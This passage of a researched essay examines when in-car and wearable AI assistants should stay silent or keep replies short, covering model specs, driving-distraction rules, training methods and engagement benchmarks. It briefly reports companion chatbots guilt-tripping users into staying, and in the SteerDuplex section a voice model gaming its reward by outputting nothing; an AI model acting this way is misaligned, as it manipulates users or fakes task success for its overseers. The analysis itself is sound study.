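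The new version replaces the detail with five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected. A model could reasonably infer from this that it should hold back when the user is driving on a slip road. But OpenAI's summary of the changes, which covers memory, personalisation, oversight and side effects, mentions no rule for a user who is busy with something dangerous.

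A new part of the Model Spec on context is more useful here. As KIberblick explains, a model should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. If a driver snaps "be quiet" during a merge, the assistant shouldn't still be giving one-word answers the next morning. An explicit instruction must also override a preference the model has only inferred, provided the instruction has the same or a higher level of authority. If the driver says "read me the whole list now", the assistant shouldn't refuse because it guesses the driver would be better off not hearing it.

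On engagement, the 2025 version barred models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or trying to sell upgrades for the company's benefit. Its list of prohibited aims was open-ended but did not name time spent or daily return. *Model Release Notes* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a section added in October 2025, at the highest level of authority, to discourage language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. That rule has little to do with a restaurant tip that comes at the wrong moment, though it is relevant to a companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty about leaving.

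Anthropic published the current version of *Claude's constitution* in January 2026. The document is addressed mainly to the model, Claude, and explains the company's reasons at length. It is more direct about engagement than OpenAI's list. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to flatter people or to aim for engagement or reliance for their own sake, but it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It also asks Claude to consider users' deeper goals and wellbeing as well as the literal request. The constitution sets no length for spoken replies and has no specific rule for someone who is driving or handling drugs.

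| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 2025 version barred a revenue goal | Not a goal in itself |
| Dependence | Discourages emotional reliance | Accepts reliance a person would endorse on reflection |
| Length and voice | Had rules in 2025, most style guidance since retired | No set limits |
| User busy with something dangerous | Only through general care for people's circumstances | Only through general care for wellbeing |

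Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that the models it has released don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes the constitution as a crucial part of training but says Claude may not always live up to it. After writing a clause about merging, a developer would still have to train and test the model on it.

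### Outside rules on screens and hours

Governments and the companies that control car software have made rules that affect AI assistants. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has voluntary guidelines for built-in car displays. They limit each glance away from the road to two seconds and the total time a driver looks away during one task to 12 seconds. An older industry guideline allows a total of 20 seconds.

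Neither limit measures how much thinking a task takes. At the rate drivers in the Gemini study glanced at the screen during conversations, they would reach the 12-second limit after about two and a half minutes. With the screen off, they could talk for hours without reaching it. Monk and colleagues point out that research has not directly linked total time looking away to crash risk, so whether a conversation stays within the limit doesn't necessarily show whether it is safe.

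NHTSA planned its guidelines in three phases. The first covered built-in displays, and the second was to cover phones and other portable devices. The third, which NHTSA has never published, was to cover voice systems.

NHTSA has proposed a study that might eventually inform a rule. Drivers would do three common tasks by voice and by touchscreen, and a fourth by voice alone, while researchers measured their gaze, pupils, heart rate and responses to a detection response task (DRT). In *CR comments to NHTSA on proposed information collection*, Consumer Reports welcomes the study but points out that the proposal doesn't mention a condition in which people only drive. Without one, the study could show that talking to a car is better than tapping its screen, which few people doubt, but not how much worse talking is than only driving. Consumer Reports also wants drivers to rate their own workload,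 and wants the study to include the kinds of failed commands that happen in practice. Even with those changes, the study would compare ways of giving commands, not the timing or length of the assistant's answers.

Apple and Google set conditions for apps on the car screens they control. In 2026, Apple opened CarPlay, which runs iPhone apps on a car's display, to conversational AI apps. Its developer guide requires these apps to work mainly by voice and not to answer with text or pictures. Google's rules for apps in cars restrict animation and scrolling text during driving, and its developer toolkit limits each task to a set number of screens, usually five. These rules keep drivers' eyes on the road, but an app could meet Apple's condition and still read out three restaurants and their opening hours while the driver merges. The condition also prevents the app from saying less by putting the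 details on the screen for later.

Other rules address how long people use chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are not talking to a person, at least every three hours of continued use. The law exempts some voice-activated assistants on stand-alone devices. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike chatbots that call for a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

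A timer of this kind depends only on how long the conversation has lasted. Sixteen-year-olds can drive in California, so one who talks to a companion app for three hours on a long drive could get the reminder at a junction.

One provision in the Chinese draft does depend on the moment. A chatbot that offers emotional companionship must let users leave easily and stop promptly when they ask to. This would forbid most of the guilt and pressure that De Freitas and his colleagues found in companion apps. It is the closest of these rules to the sterile cockpit, because it applies when the user signals that their attention belongs elsewhere. But a driver who is concentrating on a lorry probably won't give that signal.

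### A clause for the slip road

To fill the gap, a developer could start from the parts of the cockpit rule. The following clause is for an assistant in a car and assumes the car can send it a simple "wait" signal based on the map and the controls.

- **Trigger.** The signal is on from 15 seconds before a mapped merge, junction or set of road works until 5 seconds after it, and for 5 seconds after hard braking.
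- **Default.** While the signal is on, the assistant starts no conversation and stops any answer at the next natural pause. It acknowledges a request in five words or fewer, asks no questions and holds the answer.
- **Exceptions.** It may give a warning of danger to life, or information that the driver needs for driving before the signal ends. It uses one sentence.
- **Way out.** If the driver asks again, the assistant gives the answer in one sentence. If the driver tells it to be quiet, it says nothing except warnings until the driver next speaks to it.
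- **Return to normal.** When the signal ends, the assistant plays a short tone and gives the answer it was holding. Anything the driver didn't ask for goes to a list on the phone.

The 15 seconds come from the recovery times in the Utah experiments. The carmaker would be responsible for the signal, and the developer for what the assistant says while the signal is on. As with airlines, neither company should be allowed to require promotional messages during that time.

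In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Only the first of the three tests below is easy.

A driver is travelling at 80 km/h in a lane that ends in 300 metres, or 13.5 seconds, and has already signalled to merge. The driver asks the assistant for a restaurant near the hotel. It replies "After the merge", and about twenty seconds later it plays a tone and names a restaurant. If a lorry won't let the car in and the driver has to slow down, the assistant keeps waiting because the map still shows the merge ahead.

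The clause works less well if the driver asks ten seconds earlier. The assistant starts its answer, the signal comes on, and it breaks off after "The best match is". The driver is left wondering about the name, like the people who read Jessie's "one more thing". The upcoming merge is on the assistant's map, so the default needs another sentence telling it not to start an answer that won't finish before the signal.

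As the car joins the motorway, a four-year-old in the back seat starts choking on a sweet, and the driver shouts to ask what to do. The clause's exception covers any danger to life, so the assistant can tell the driver to pull over as soon as it's safe. It shouldn't recite first aid instructions that the driver can't follow while driving. If the exception covered only dangers on the road, the assistant would have to stay quiet.

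Once the car has stopped, the driver needs those instructions immediately and in full. But if it has stopped on the hard shoulder just short of the merge, it is still inside the quiet zone on the map, so the clause allows the assistant only one sentence at a time. The trigger therefore has to switch off as soon as the car is parked, which a developer could easily overlook.

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses an assistant in an earpiece. There is no map or steering wheel, so the signal to say less needs a different trigger. Many hospitals have nurses scan a barcode before giving a drug. The signal could come on with that scan and go off when the nurse records the dose.

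The default carries over unchanged, so a message about the staff rota can go on the list, but the exceptions need to change. The assistant should speak up about any mistake in the task itself, because catching such errors is a large part of its value to the nurse. This includes a dose that is somewhat too high, even though it may not threaten the patient's life. If the nurse forgets to record the dose, the assistant might stay silent for the rest of the shift, including about other patients, so after a few minutes it could vibrate once to ask whether the job is finished.

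The structure seems to transfer from cars to hospitals, but people who know the work need to define the trigger and the exceptions. A general developer such as OpenAI could put the structure in its specification and leave carmakers and hospitals to define the rest. Under the Model Spec, companies that build products on OpenAI's models can already give those models instructions that take priority over the user's.

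### Fixed rules or the model's judgement

A company could also skip the clause and rely on the model to work out when to be quiet. Anthropic generally leans towards this approach. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) says the company is betting on reasoning about values and judgement as well as on guardrails. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference, even though OpenAI talks more about judgement than it used to.

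The choking child is a good argument for letting the model use judgement. A list of exceptions will always be incomplete, and someone writing a rule about staying quiet during merging is unlikely to think of a child choking on a sweet. A capable model that understood why it was meant to be quiet would see at once that the reason no longer applied.

In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI argued for fixed defaults because having a model derive the right behaviour from general principles each time, though possible in theory, would be impractical and less predictable for users. For example, a driver who has learned that the assistant always goes quiet before a junction doesn't need to wonder whether it has stopped working. A tester can also check a fixed rule by driving past a hundred junctions, while a model's judgement may change with the wording of the request or with the next update.

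The history of the cockpit rule supports the same conclusion. The pilots of Eastern 212 had good judgement about flying. Each new remark about used cars during a quiet moment on the approach probably seemed harmless, as most such remarks on most flights would have been. People are bad at noticing when ordinary talk has become dangerous, and there is no obvious reason a language model trained on their ratings would be better. Under the FAA's rule, pilots no longer have to make that judgement. They only have to decide whether a particular message concerns safety, which is easier.

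An assistant could divide the work the same way, with a rule that sets when to be quiet and what to do by default, and a model that decides the exceptions. The car itself could enforce the rule for unprompted speech by muting the assistant, as an airliner holds back its own alerts, so that training for engagement could not weaken it. Muting replies too would be a mistake, because it would silence the answer about the child.

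The weakness of this division is that a model prone to talking can justify almost any remark on safety grounds. It could recommend a restaurant, for example, because the driver may be hungry and hungry drivers are less alert. The developer would have to log every exception and check whether drivers needed it. If most were like the restaurant recommendation, the exception would need narrower wording.

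### Whether holding back is paternalistic

The driver is an adult who asked a question and wants the answer now. An assistant that decides not to answer now is replacing the driver's view of what is good for them with its own. OpenAI warns in its new Model Spec, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency, "risking paternalism or worse".

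This objection applies only to answers that the user has asked for. Much of what an assistant would hold back is unrequested suggestions, and withholding those doesn't override any decision, because the user hasn't made one.

Drivers are poor judges of their own distraction, but this doesn't answer the charge of paternalism, because paternalism is usually defended on the grounds that people judge poorly. People also misjudge their diets and their savings, and most of them would still object to an assistant that managed either without permission.

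A better reply is that a driver who is distracted while merging also endangers other people, such as the lorry driver alongside, who have not agreed to the risk. The same is true of a nurse who is distracted while measuring out a patient's drug. Societies accept limits on drivers, such as bans on texting, that they would reject for people at home, mainly because drivers can harm others. Delaying a restaurant recommendation by twenty seconds is a very mild limit to impose for the same reason.

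The delay also doesn't change the driver's goal. OpenAI asks its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, without treating that guess as a decision the user has already made. A carmaker doesn't have to guess, because it can explain the quiet periods while the car is parked, let the driver choose how strict they should be, and keep to that choice on the road. When the assistant holds an answer, it is then following an instruction the driver gave when they could think clearly. If the driver has changed their mind, the exception in the clause still lets them get the answer in one sentence.

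That override weakens the protection, since some people will ask twice in the middle of a merge. A stricter clause would have the assistant refuse until the lane had ended. But drivers who feel that the car is arguing with them may pick up their phones, which is worse, and one sentence takes a few seconds of attention. The looser version seems the better default for ordinary drivers. An employer could reasonably set a stricter one for its bus drivers, as the FAA did for pilots.

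The objection is much stronger when nobody else is at risk. Suppose a novelist working on a difficult chapter asks an assistant for the cricket score. She may lose her thread and regret asking, but whether to interrupt her work is her decision. Making her wait until the end of the paragraph would not protect anyone else, unlike in the lorry driver's case. The assistant should tell her the score briefly, and hold answers back only if she has asked it to.

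## Models trained to stay silent or be brief

A developer who writes a clause about merging still has to train a model to follow it. Ordinary chat models are a poor starting point because they reply whenever their turn comes. An assistant that listens continuously has to choose silence repeatedly, sometimes several times a second.

Researchers have tried three main ways to teach an assistant when to stay quiet. They show the model examples of moments when it should say nothing, penalise it for speaking while it learns by trial and error, or add a classifier that decides whether it speaks at all. Any of these can go too far and produce an assistant that never speaks. Most of the resulting systems learn to judge whether a message is relevant, but not whether the user is busy.

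### A token for silence

A language model builds its output by picking tokens one at a time from a fixed vocabulary. In *I'll Keep an Ear Out*, Yadav, Shrivastava and colleagues at Meta (2026) added two tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen2-Audio-7B, an open model that takes in sound as well as text. One token means "interrupt" and the other means "stay silent". The researchers had in mind wearable devices for Deaf and hard-of-hearing people. The user gives a single instruction, such as "alert me if a dog barks", and for each stretch of sound the model then produces either the interrupt token followed by a message, or the silence token alone.

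The training examples cover four situations:

- **Onset.** Irrelevant sound gives way to the sound the user asked about, and the model should interrupt.
- **Already under way.** The whole stretch contains the relevant sound, as it would if the model had missed the start. It should still interrupt.
- **Irrelevant.** The user didn't ask about this sound, and the model should stay silent.
- **Repeat.** The sound is relevant, but the conversation history shows that the model has already reported it. It should stay silent.

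Training reduces a penalty called the loss. When silence is correct, the loss is

−log P(silence token),

so giving that token a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and giving it 0.1 costs 2.30. When an interruption is correct, the loss adds up the same quantity for the interrupt token and for each token of the message. Most sound calls for silence, so the researchers discarded silent examples until they had equal numbers of both kinds.

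They tested the model on ESC-50, a set of clean five-second recordings of 50 everyday sounds, and on noisy recordings from real kitchens, which it had not trained on. For comparison, they tested the original model and a version trained only to name sounds.

| Recordings | Model | Onsets caught | Silent for irrelevant sounds | Silent for repeats | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean clips | Untrained | 100% | 59.9% | 0.2% | 74.1% |
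| Clean clips | Trained to name sounds | 98.1% | 98.1% | 10.1% | 79.8% |
| Clean clips | Trained with the two tokens | 99.8% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Kitchens | Untrained | 98.3% | 3.9% | not tested | 66.9% |
| Kitchens | Trained to name sounds | 50.2% | 96.1% | not tested | 65.2% |
| Kitchens | Trained with the two tokens | 96.7% | 10.1% | not tested | 67.5% |

On the clean clips, the untrained model detected the start of every sound but repeated its alert nearly every time the sound continued. Training it to name sounds barely reduced the repeats, since a model can recognise a bark without keeping track of whether it has already reported it. Training with the two tokens removed all the repeats.

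The trained model took an average of 3.5 seconds to react to a sound. That is fast enough for a doorbell, but a car at 100 km/h covers nearly 100 metres in that time.

### What the F1 score leaves out

In the kitchens, the trained model raised a false alarm for nine out of ten irrelevant sounds, yet it had the highest F1 score of the three. The score combines two figures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

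Precision is the share of interruptions that were correct, and recall here is the share of onsets the model caught. Neither directly measures how often the model stayed silent when it should have. False alarms lower precision, but how much depends on the number of irrelevant sounds in the test. The published figures imply roughly one irrelevant sound for each onset. On such a test, a device that interrupted at every sound would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7%, less than a point below the trained model's F1 score.

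A real kitchen has many more irrelevant sounds. Suppose the user asked about 5 of every 100 sounds. At the measured rates, the trained model would give about 5 correct alerts and 85 false ones. The model that had only learned to name sounds would give 2 or 3 correct alerts and 4 false ones. Their F1 scores would be about 10% and 45%, which reverses the order in the table.

Yadav and colleagues attribute the naming model's silence to a failure to recognise unfamiliar sounds, not to good judgement. This is probably right, and nobody would want a smoke alarm detector that misses half of all alarms. But people would also soon stop using a device that gave 17 or 18 false alerts for every correct one. The researchers blame their clean training clips and suggest more varied recordings or an adjusted threshold. *Audio Interaction Model* (2026) describes a system whose training partly followed the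 first suggestion, with checked examples of harmless or irrelevant sounds that should get no response.

The equal numbers of examples may be part of the problem, because they train the model as if half of all sounds deserved an alert. If it gives a sound an 80% chance of deserving one, the odds are 4 to 1. In a kitchen where irrelevant sounds outnumber relevant ones 19 to 1, the odds should be 4 to 19, or a chance of about 17%. The model's interruptions would be right more often than wrong only if it interrupted when its estimate was above 95%. This calculation assumes that the sounds resemble those in training, but in the kitchens they did not.

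None of the four situations depends on what the user is doing. The model would report a new bark whether the user was pouring boiling water or reading.

### Weighing words against metres

When a driver needs a warning, silence is no use, but a long sentence may arrive too late. Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025), in *Timing the Message*, trained a system at the Toyota Research Institute to make this trade-off. It describes each message by three variables:

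- **c**, the topic, such as "slow down" or "merge left";
- **k**, the number of words the driver must hear before being able to act;
- **l**, the total length in words.

The driver then takes a further time d, the reaction delay, to begin acting. All times are measured in words, at about 0.3 seconds each, so the driver starts to act after

0.3 × (k + d) seconds.

The paper's example is a motorway merge. The 11-word warning "Ease off the gas, there's a car entering from your right" takes 3.3 seconds to say, during which a driver going 30 metres a second (108 km/h) travels 99 metres. "Slow down!" takes 0.6 seconds, during which the driver travels 18 metres. But a driver who hears only "Slow down!" doesn't know why, and may brake so hard that the car behind runs into them.

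The driver can start to act on the long warning before it ends. The researchers assumed a reaction delay of two words. "Gas" is the fourth word, so the driver eases off after 1.8 seconds, or 54 metres. If the assistant gave the reason first ("There's a car entering from your right, ease off the gas"), the driver would not know what to do until the eleventh word and would react after 117 metres. Putting the instruction first saves 63 metres without removing a word. Hsu and colleagues recommend this order when time is short.

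The system learned by reinforcement learning in three simulations: landing a spacecraft, driving past merging traffic and cooking in a shared kitchen. At each step it could stay silent or choose values for c, k and l, which a lookup table turned into a phrase of two to five words. It could also cut off its own message if the situation changed. In the spacecraft game, it earned 300 points for a safe landing and lost 300 for a crash, 20 for entering a danger zone and 1 for starting a message. In the driving simulation, it lost 0.3 points for each message, on top of the simulator's usual rewards for driving.

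These penalties do little to discourage the system from sending messages. In the spacecraft game, a message that cuts the risk of a crash by one percentage point is worth 3 points, even before counting the chance of a landing, and the penalty for sending it is only 1 point. The penalty is the same for a five-word message as for a two-word one, so long messages are discouraged only by the time they take.

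The system succeeded in 93% of driving runs, compared with 28% for a version trained as if people understood and reacted instantly. In the spacecraft game, the rates were 97% and 22%. The abstract reports an improvement of over 40%, well below the gaps in these results. Nearly all of the improvement came from allowing for the time speech takes, which alone raised success to 87% in driving and 94% in the spacecraft game. Also allowing for the reaction delay added a few percentage points, which in driving was within the variation between training runs.

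All the humans were simulated. The driver was a set of rules for following cars and changing lanes, and a language model estimated how much of each message a person would have understood after each word. The simulated driver acted on only 18% of the best system's messages in the driving runs. The other 82% placed no burden on that driver, but a real driver would have had to listen to them.

The researchers also built some of the benefit of longer messages into the simulation. The simulated driver acted on a two-word warning for two steps and a five-word warning for eight. This makes it hard to interpret the rise in success from 93% to 97% with longer messages.

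In the spacecraft game, systems trained for reaction delays of around two words succeeded about 96% of the time at that delay but never at three words (0.9 seconds). A system trained for the longer delay succeeded 11% of the time. Drivers in the Gemini study took about a second to press a switch when they felt a buzz. Their task was different, so the Toyota system wouldn't necessarily fail on the road, but reactions that slow are why it needs testing with real drivers.

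In a harder version of the game, the researchers gave the system extra reward for longer messages. It sent short alerts near danger, longer ones once the spacecraft was stable, and none when the pilot could land unaided, a pattern that a fixed word limit could not have produced.

### A gate in front of the model

A gate decides whether an assistant should speak, separately from what it should say. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) tested gates for an assistant that follows its wearer's conversations and offers hints of one to three words, such as a name the wearer is trying to remember. They based their two-model version on *LlamaPIE* (2025), an in-ear assistant that raised people's accuracy on a test from 37% to 87%. Users found it much less disruptive to their conversation than asking ChatGPT for help.

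At each pause, the gate produces a score between 0 and 1, and the assistant speaks only if the score meets a threshold the developer sets. The test had 28,058 pauses, of which 11.96% needed a hint according to the labels. With the threshold at 0.60, the assistant gave a hint at 84% of those pauses. It gave 3,682 hints in total, and 23.5% of them, about one per conversation, came when it should have stayed silent.

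Raising the threshold reduces unwanted hints but also loses some good ones. At the original setting, the gate triggered hints at 3.5% of the pauses that needed silence. Limiting this to 1% would cut unwanted hints from about 870 to 250, but the share of needed hints delivered with exactly the expected words would fall from 26% to 21%. Talukder and Haque argue that this balance should depend on the setting, because a missed hint leaves the wearer no worse off than without an assistant, while a false alarm interrupts everyone in the conversation.

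A threshold is a convenient way to limit how often an assistant speaks because a developer can change it without retraining. A car's "wait" signal could raise it during a merge and lower it afterwards. But the same value can produce different behavior in different models. In the worst case Talukder and Haque found, using another gate's threshold lowered a model's F1 by 28 points. Updating the gate could therefore make an assistant speak much more often even if nobody changed the threshold.

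The gate can also share a network with the model that writes the hint. In the shared version, a classifier reads the model's internal state partway through its layers, and the remaining layers run only if the classifier triggers a hint. This matched the separate gate's accuracy and took less computing time. For a car, a separate gate has an advantage that these tests didn't measure, which is that a company could retrain the talking model to be more engaging without changing the gate that controls when it may talk.

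A general-purpose model prompted to act as the gate had an F1 score of 0.14 without examples and 0.19 with four, compared with 0.80 for the trained gate. Prompting worked better in group discussions in *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5.4 was told to first work out whether the group needed help. On turns labelled for silence, it replied 39.3% of the time. The ordinary version replied every time, but it was required to write a reply.

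*ProACT* also reports unjustified silence on only 4.7% of the turns labeled as needing help. The model was silent on about 28% of those turns, but an AI judge rated most of the silences as justified because the people were already solving the problem. Those ratings may be fair, but the 4.7% figure depends on them.

The gating study has a similar weakness. A language model wrote its conversations and labeled which pauses needed a hint. On recordings of real meetings, a trained gate was barely better at picking the right moments than a simple baseline using observable details of the conversation. Human raters judged hints only at moments already labeled as needing one, so their ratings provide little evidence about whether the gate's timing suited people.

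### How a model learns never to speak

A model that chooses when to speak can easily learn to stay silent, because silence is usually correct. *Aero Realtime* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that watches video, listens and chooses either a piece of a word or a silence token every 80 milliseconds, which is 7,500 choices in ten minutes. If the model should say 15 tokens in that time, always choosing silence is correct 99.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that the large share of silent slots is one reason their model scored below the strongest existing ones on a test of video understanding, but they did not test this separately.

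Some developers give speaking and silence different weights in training. *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) says that with equal weights its model "simply learns to stay silent". Its remedy gives each kind of decision the weight

weight = (silent decisions + speaking decisions) ÷ (2 × decisions of that kind).

With 990 silent decisions and 10 speaking ones, each silent decision gets a weight of about 0.5 and each speaking one a weight of 50, so each kind has a total weight of 500. *LibriSpeech-Real-QA* (2026) describes a similar balance for a model that answers questions about live speech, and *AURA* (2026) uses a balanced loss for the same reason in a video assistant. Like Meta's equal numbers, these weights can make a model speak too often unless someone adjusts its threshold for speaking to ordinary conditions.

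A more selective method keeps the silences that are most useful for training. *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild* (2026) gives full weight to the first silence after a response, less to the silences that follow it, and extra weight to the start of a response. The model still learns when to stop talking, and long quiet stretches don't outweigh everything else in training. *BLIP-Live* (2026) likewise drops much of the repeated silence from its training data, but includes quiet stretches after a response so that the model learns to stay quiet once it has spoken.

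Reinforcement learning can reach the same dead end through the price of speaking. Suppose a correct interruption earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and silence earns nothing. Speaking pays only if the chance of being right is above

λ ÷ (1 + λ).

With the penalty λ at 1, the model has to be at least 50% sure that an interruption will help before it speaks, and with λ at 9, at least 90% sure. If it is never more than 80% sure early in training, it learns to stop speaking when λ is 9. It then gets no more feedback about which interruptions would have helped, so it may never become sure enough to start again.

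A moderate penalty for wrong interruptions can work well. *Pulse* (2026) trained a model to step in during a long task when something it remembers about the user conflicts with what is happening. With no penalty, the model interrupted 557 times and was correct 68.4% of the time. With a penalty of 1 point, it interrupted 346 times and was correct 81.2% of the time. The penalty removed about 110 wrong interruptions and 100 correct ones. Performance on the tasks still improved slightly, perhaps because each wrong interruption had led to needless replanning.

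*When2Speak* (2026), a paper on assistants in group conversations, found that ordinary training on examples made its model too reluctant to speak. Its developers then used a reward with several parts, including one for speaking at about the right time and a penalty for false interruptions. Raising only the penalty would have made the model even more reluctant.

The Toyota system's penalty for speaking was too small to silence it directly, but a message that always comes too late loses points without earning any. When Hsu and colleagues trained the system for pilots with a reaction delay of four words, it spoke about a third less than with a delay of two words, and only 10% of runs succeeded. The system may have learned to speak less because its messages came too late to help.

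A badly designed reward can also encourage silence. *SteerDuplex* (2026) describes voice models that can listen and talk at the same time, and that should stop when the user interrupts. A model that never speaks is always quiet when the user cuts in, so it can earn a reward for stopping without learning to give way. When the researchers rewarded only prompt responses to interruption, the model earned a reward of 0.67, but 25 of its 96 outputs were empty and it scored zero on a broader test of conversation. Giving credit only when the model had been speaking before the interruption closes this loophole. An assistant in a car would need the same precaution. If a developer rewarded it for saying little during merges, it could earn a perfect score by staying silent even when the driver needed help with a choking child.

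A gate that always kept the assistant silent would have been right at 88% of the pauses in the hint study. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026) describes a contest entry for assistants that watch through a wearable camera, and its first model came close to never speaking. The model had perfect precision because it never spoke at a wrong moment, but it spoke at only 146 of the 1,058 moments when the user needed help, missing 86% of them.

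The developers had trained that model to decide whether to speak and to write the message in a single output. The decision was only a small part of that long output, so it had little influence on training. They replaced the model with one that outputs only "yes" or "no", and took the message from a template. A yes-or-no gate like this is also easier to fix than the other methods, because lowering the threshold for speaking may be enough if the gate still scores the right moments above the wrong ones.

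### Training on how busy the user is

The clearest example of training on the user's situation predates current assistants. Wu, Martelaro and colleagues (2021), in *Is Now a Good Time?*, used data from drivers who repeatedly answered the title question during a 50-minute drive. According to FAR-Lab's *Is Now a Good Time?*, the full dataset covers 61 drivers on a 28.5-kilometre route and was collected with funding from the Toyota Research Institute. It includes data from the car's controls, signals from the driver's body, and video of the driver and the road.

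The network predicted the drivers' answers with an F1 score of 0.874. The researchers trained it to avoid mistaking a bad moment for a good one, which could distract a driver or lead them to turn the system off. Even cautious versions left plenty of moments for talking, and most of the bad moments were short, so drivers, like the office workers in the Microsoft study, would rarely have to wait long for a message.

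Drivers often misjudge their own distraction, so the team also asked outside raters whether each moment looked safe. The network predicted those ratings slightly better, at 0.891. Unlike the desk raters who train chat models, these raters judged the driving situation. But they could not see how much attention the driver had left, and a driver on a calm-looking road may be working hard to find the right exit. A DRT during the same drive would have measured this without relying on either group's opinion.

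Wu's network predicts only whether a moment is suitable. An assistant that also weighs the message and chooses its length could use that prediction to decide when to wait. *GazeMind* (2026) describes a similar component for smart glasses. It uses a language model to estimate cognitive load from eye movements, and its developers suggest that an assistant could use the estimate to hold notifications or simplify its answers.

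In *ProVoice*, Susak, Liu and colleagues (2026) used drivers' reports of workload to design an in-car assistant. Nineteen people drove a simulated route in virtual reality, and after each drive they rated how useful and predictable the assistant was and how mentally demanding the task had been. An algorithm used the ratings to choose the next version's alert volume, visual display and degree of independence. Reported mental demand fell over successive drives, but everyone repeated the same scenario, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The algorithm learned how the assistant should present itself and how much it should do unasked, but not when it should stay silent.

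Xuan and colleagues used 1,000 simulated people to train an assistant that decides at each moment whether the user's activity leaves room for an interruption. For example, a person who is cooking might accept an interruption while washing their hands but not while cutting ingredients. The assistant's decisions matched the simulated users' wishes 81.7% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the untrained model.

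The baseline makes this improvement look larger than it is. When a model can only speak or stay silent, either always speaking or always staying silent must be right at least half the time. The untrained model scored 14%, which suggests that it nearly always chose wrongly or gave unusable answers. The simulated users also could not actually be distracted, and the 34 people in the follow-up study were looking at storyboards rather than cutting ingredients.

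None of these systems learns when to speak from a measured drop in the user's performance, but the existing methods could probably be extended to do this. Meta's four situations could have a fifth, in which a message is new and relevant but the user is too busy for it. The training data would include the same restaurant request made in a parked car, where the right output is a full answer, and during a merge, where it is a short acknowledgement. Because the wording would be identical, the model would have to use the information about the driver to choose the right output. The data would also need urgent messages during merges, so that the model didn't learn to ignore drivers whenever they were busy.

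A model that defers an answer would need to keep it in memory. *BLIP-Live* has a "hold" token as well as a silence token, but neither changes the model's memory. To support deferral, the hold token would have to store the pending answer and when it expires, or the user would never hear it.

Reinforcement learning could replace Toyota's hand-picked penalty per message with one based on lost attention. By the Gemini study's figures, drivers would miss about one more signal for every three 30-word answers, each lasting nine seconds, and about one more for every 20 five-word answers. The penalty should probably be higher during a merge than on that study's quiet roads. Developers could measure it in a simulator by playing answers of different lengths while drivers merged and responded to the DRT.

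## Benchmarks that test respect for attention

A developer who trains an assistant to hold back has to check that it does, both initially and after every update. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of test situations with a rule for scoring the replies. Three recent benchmarks, *EUDAIMONIA*, HumaneBench and ImpactBench, can help show whether a model tries to keep people talking, but their published descriptions include no test in which the user is driving, giving medication or otherwise busy.

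### From shared chats to 3,147 checks

*EUDAIMONIA* is based on a code of conduct for chatbots, written with advice from more than 30 psychologists and from safety staff at AI companies. Under the code, a chatbot should be clear that it isn't human, should not replace people's relationships, and should not prolong conversations against the user's interests. The benchmark covers nine requirements that a judge can check in a single reply, including a ban on engagement hooks.

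The test messages come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT. The researchers looked for opening messages where ChatGPT's reply had broken a requirement.

| Stage | Messages left |
|---|---|
| Public conversations | about 3,200,000 |
| In English, without duplicates | 1,442,077 |
| Casual conversation | 560,969 |
| ChatGPT's reply broke a requirement | 1,047 |
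| Near-duplicates and mislabelled messages removed | 322 |

Three AI models judged the replies in turn, starting with the cheapest, because running the best one on every message would have cost too much. To add variety, the researchers also had AI models rewrite messages that were narrowly rejected, keeping the topic and tone but making a violation more likely. They kept 647 rewrites, for a total of 969 messages.

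Three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, then answered every message. Each requirement that any of them broke became a check for that message, as did those the filters had already found. This gave 3,147 checks, about three per message. Because every check marks a place where an older model went wrong, a model that fails half of them probably misbehaves in far fewer than half of its ordinary conversations.

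The rewrites may be less natural than the researchers think. Seven people tried to pick the real message from pairs of real and rewritten ones, and were right only 29% of the time. The researchers conclude that people can't tell them apart, but guessing would have produced the right answer about half the time, so the low score suggests that people saw a difference and misread it. The results don't depend much on the rewrites, though, because models that did well on them also tended to do well on the real messages (a correlation of 0.92).

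### What counts as a hook

About 510 of the checks concern engagement hooks. The judge looks for eight patterns:

- a cliffhanger, or information held back that the reply could have given at once;
- an unfinished thread, such as "Remind me to tell you about...";
- guilt about the user's absence;
- a promise to always be there;
- an invitation to return that isn't tied to a task;
- excitement that the user has come;
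- a call to action, such as "Try it and let me know!";
- more warmth than the request called for.

Any one item on the list is enough for a violation, unless the user asked for a chatty companion. The list doesn't include length or closing questions. The general definition might cover asking whether the user wants a quiet or a lively restaurant, but a two-minute list of restaurants with no closing question would pass.

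The cliffhanger rule could also penalise restraint. An assistant that tells a merging driver "Restaurants near the hotel, after the merge" is withholding information it could give at once, and a judge who didn't know about the merge could reasonably call that a hook.

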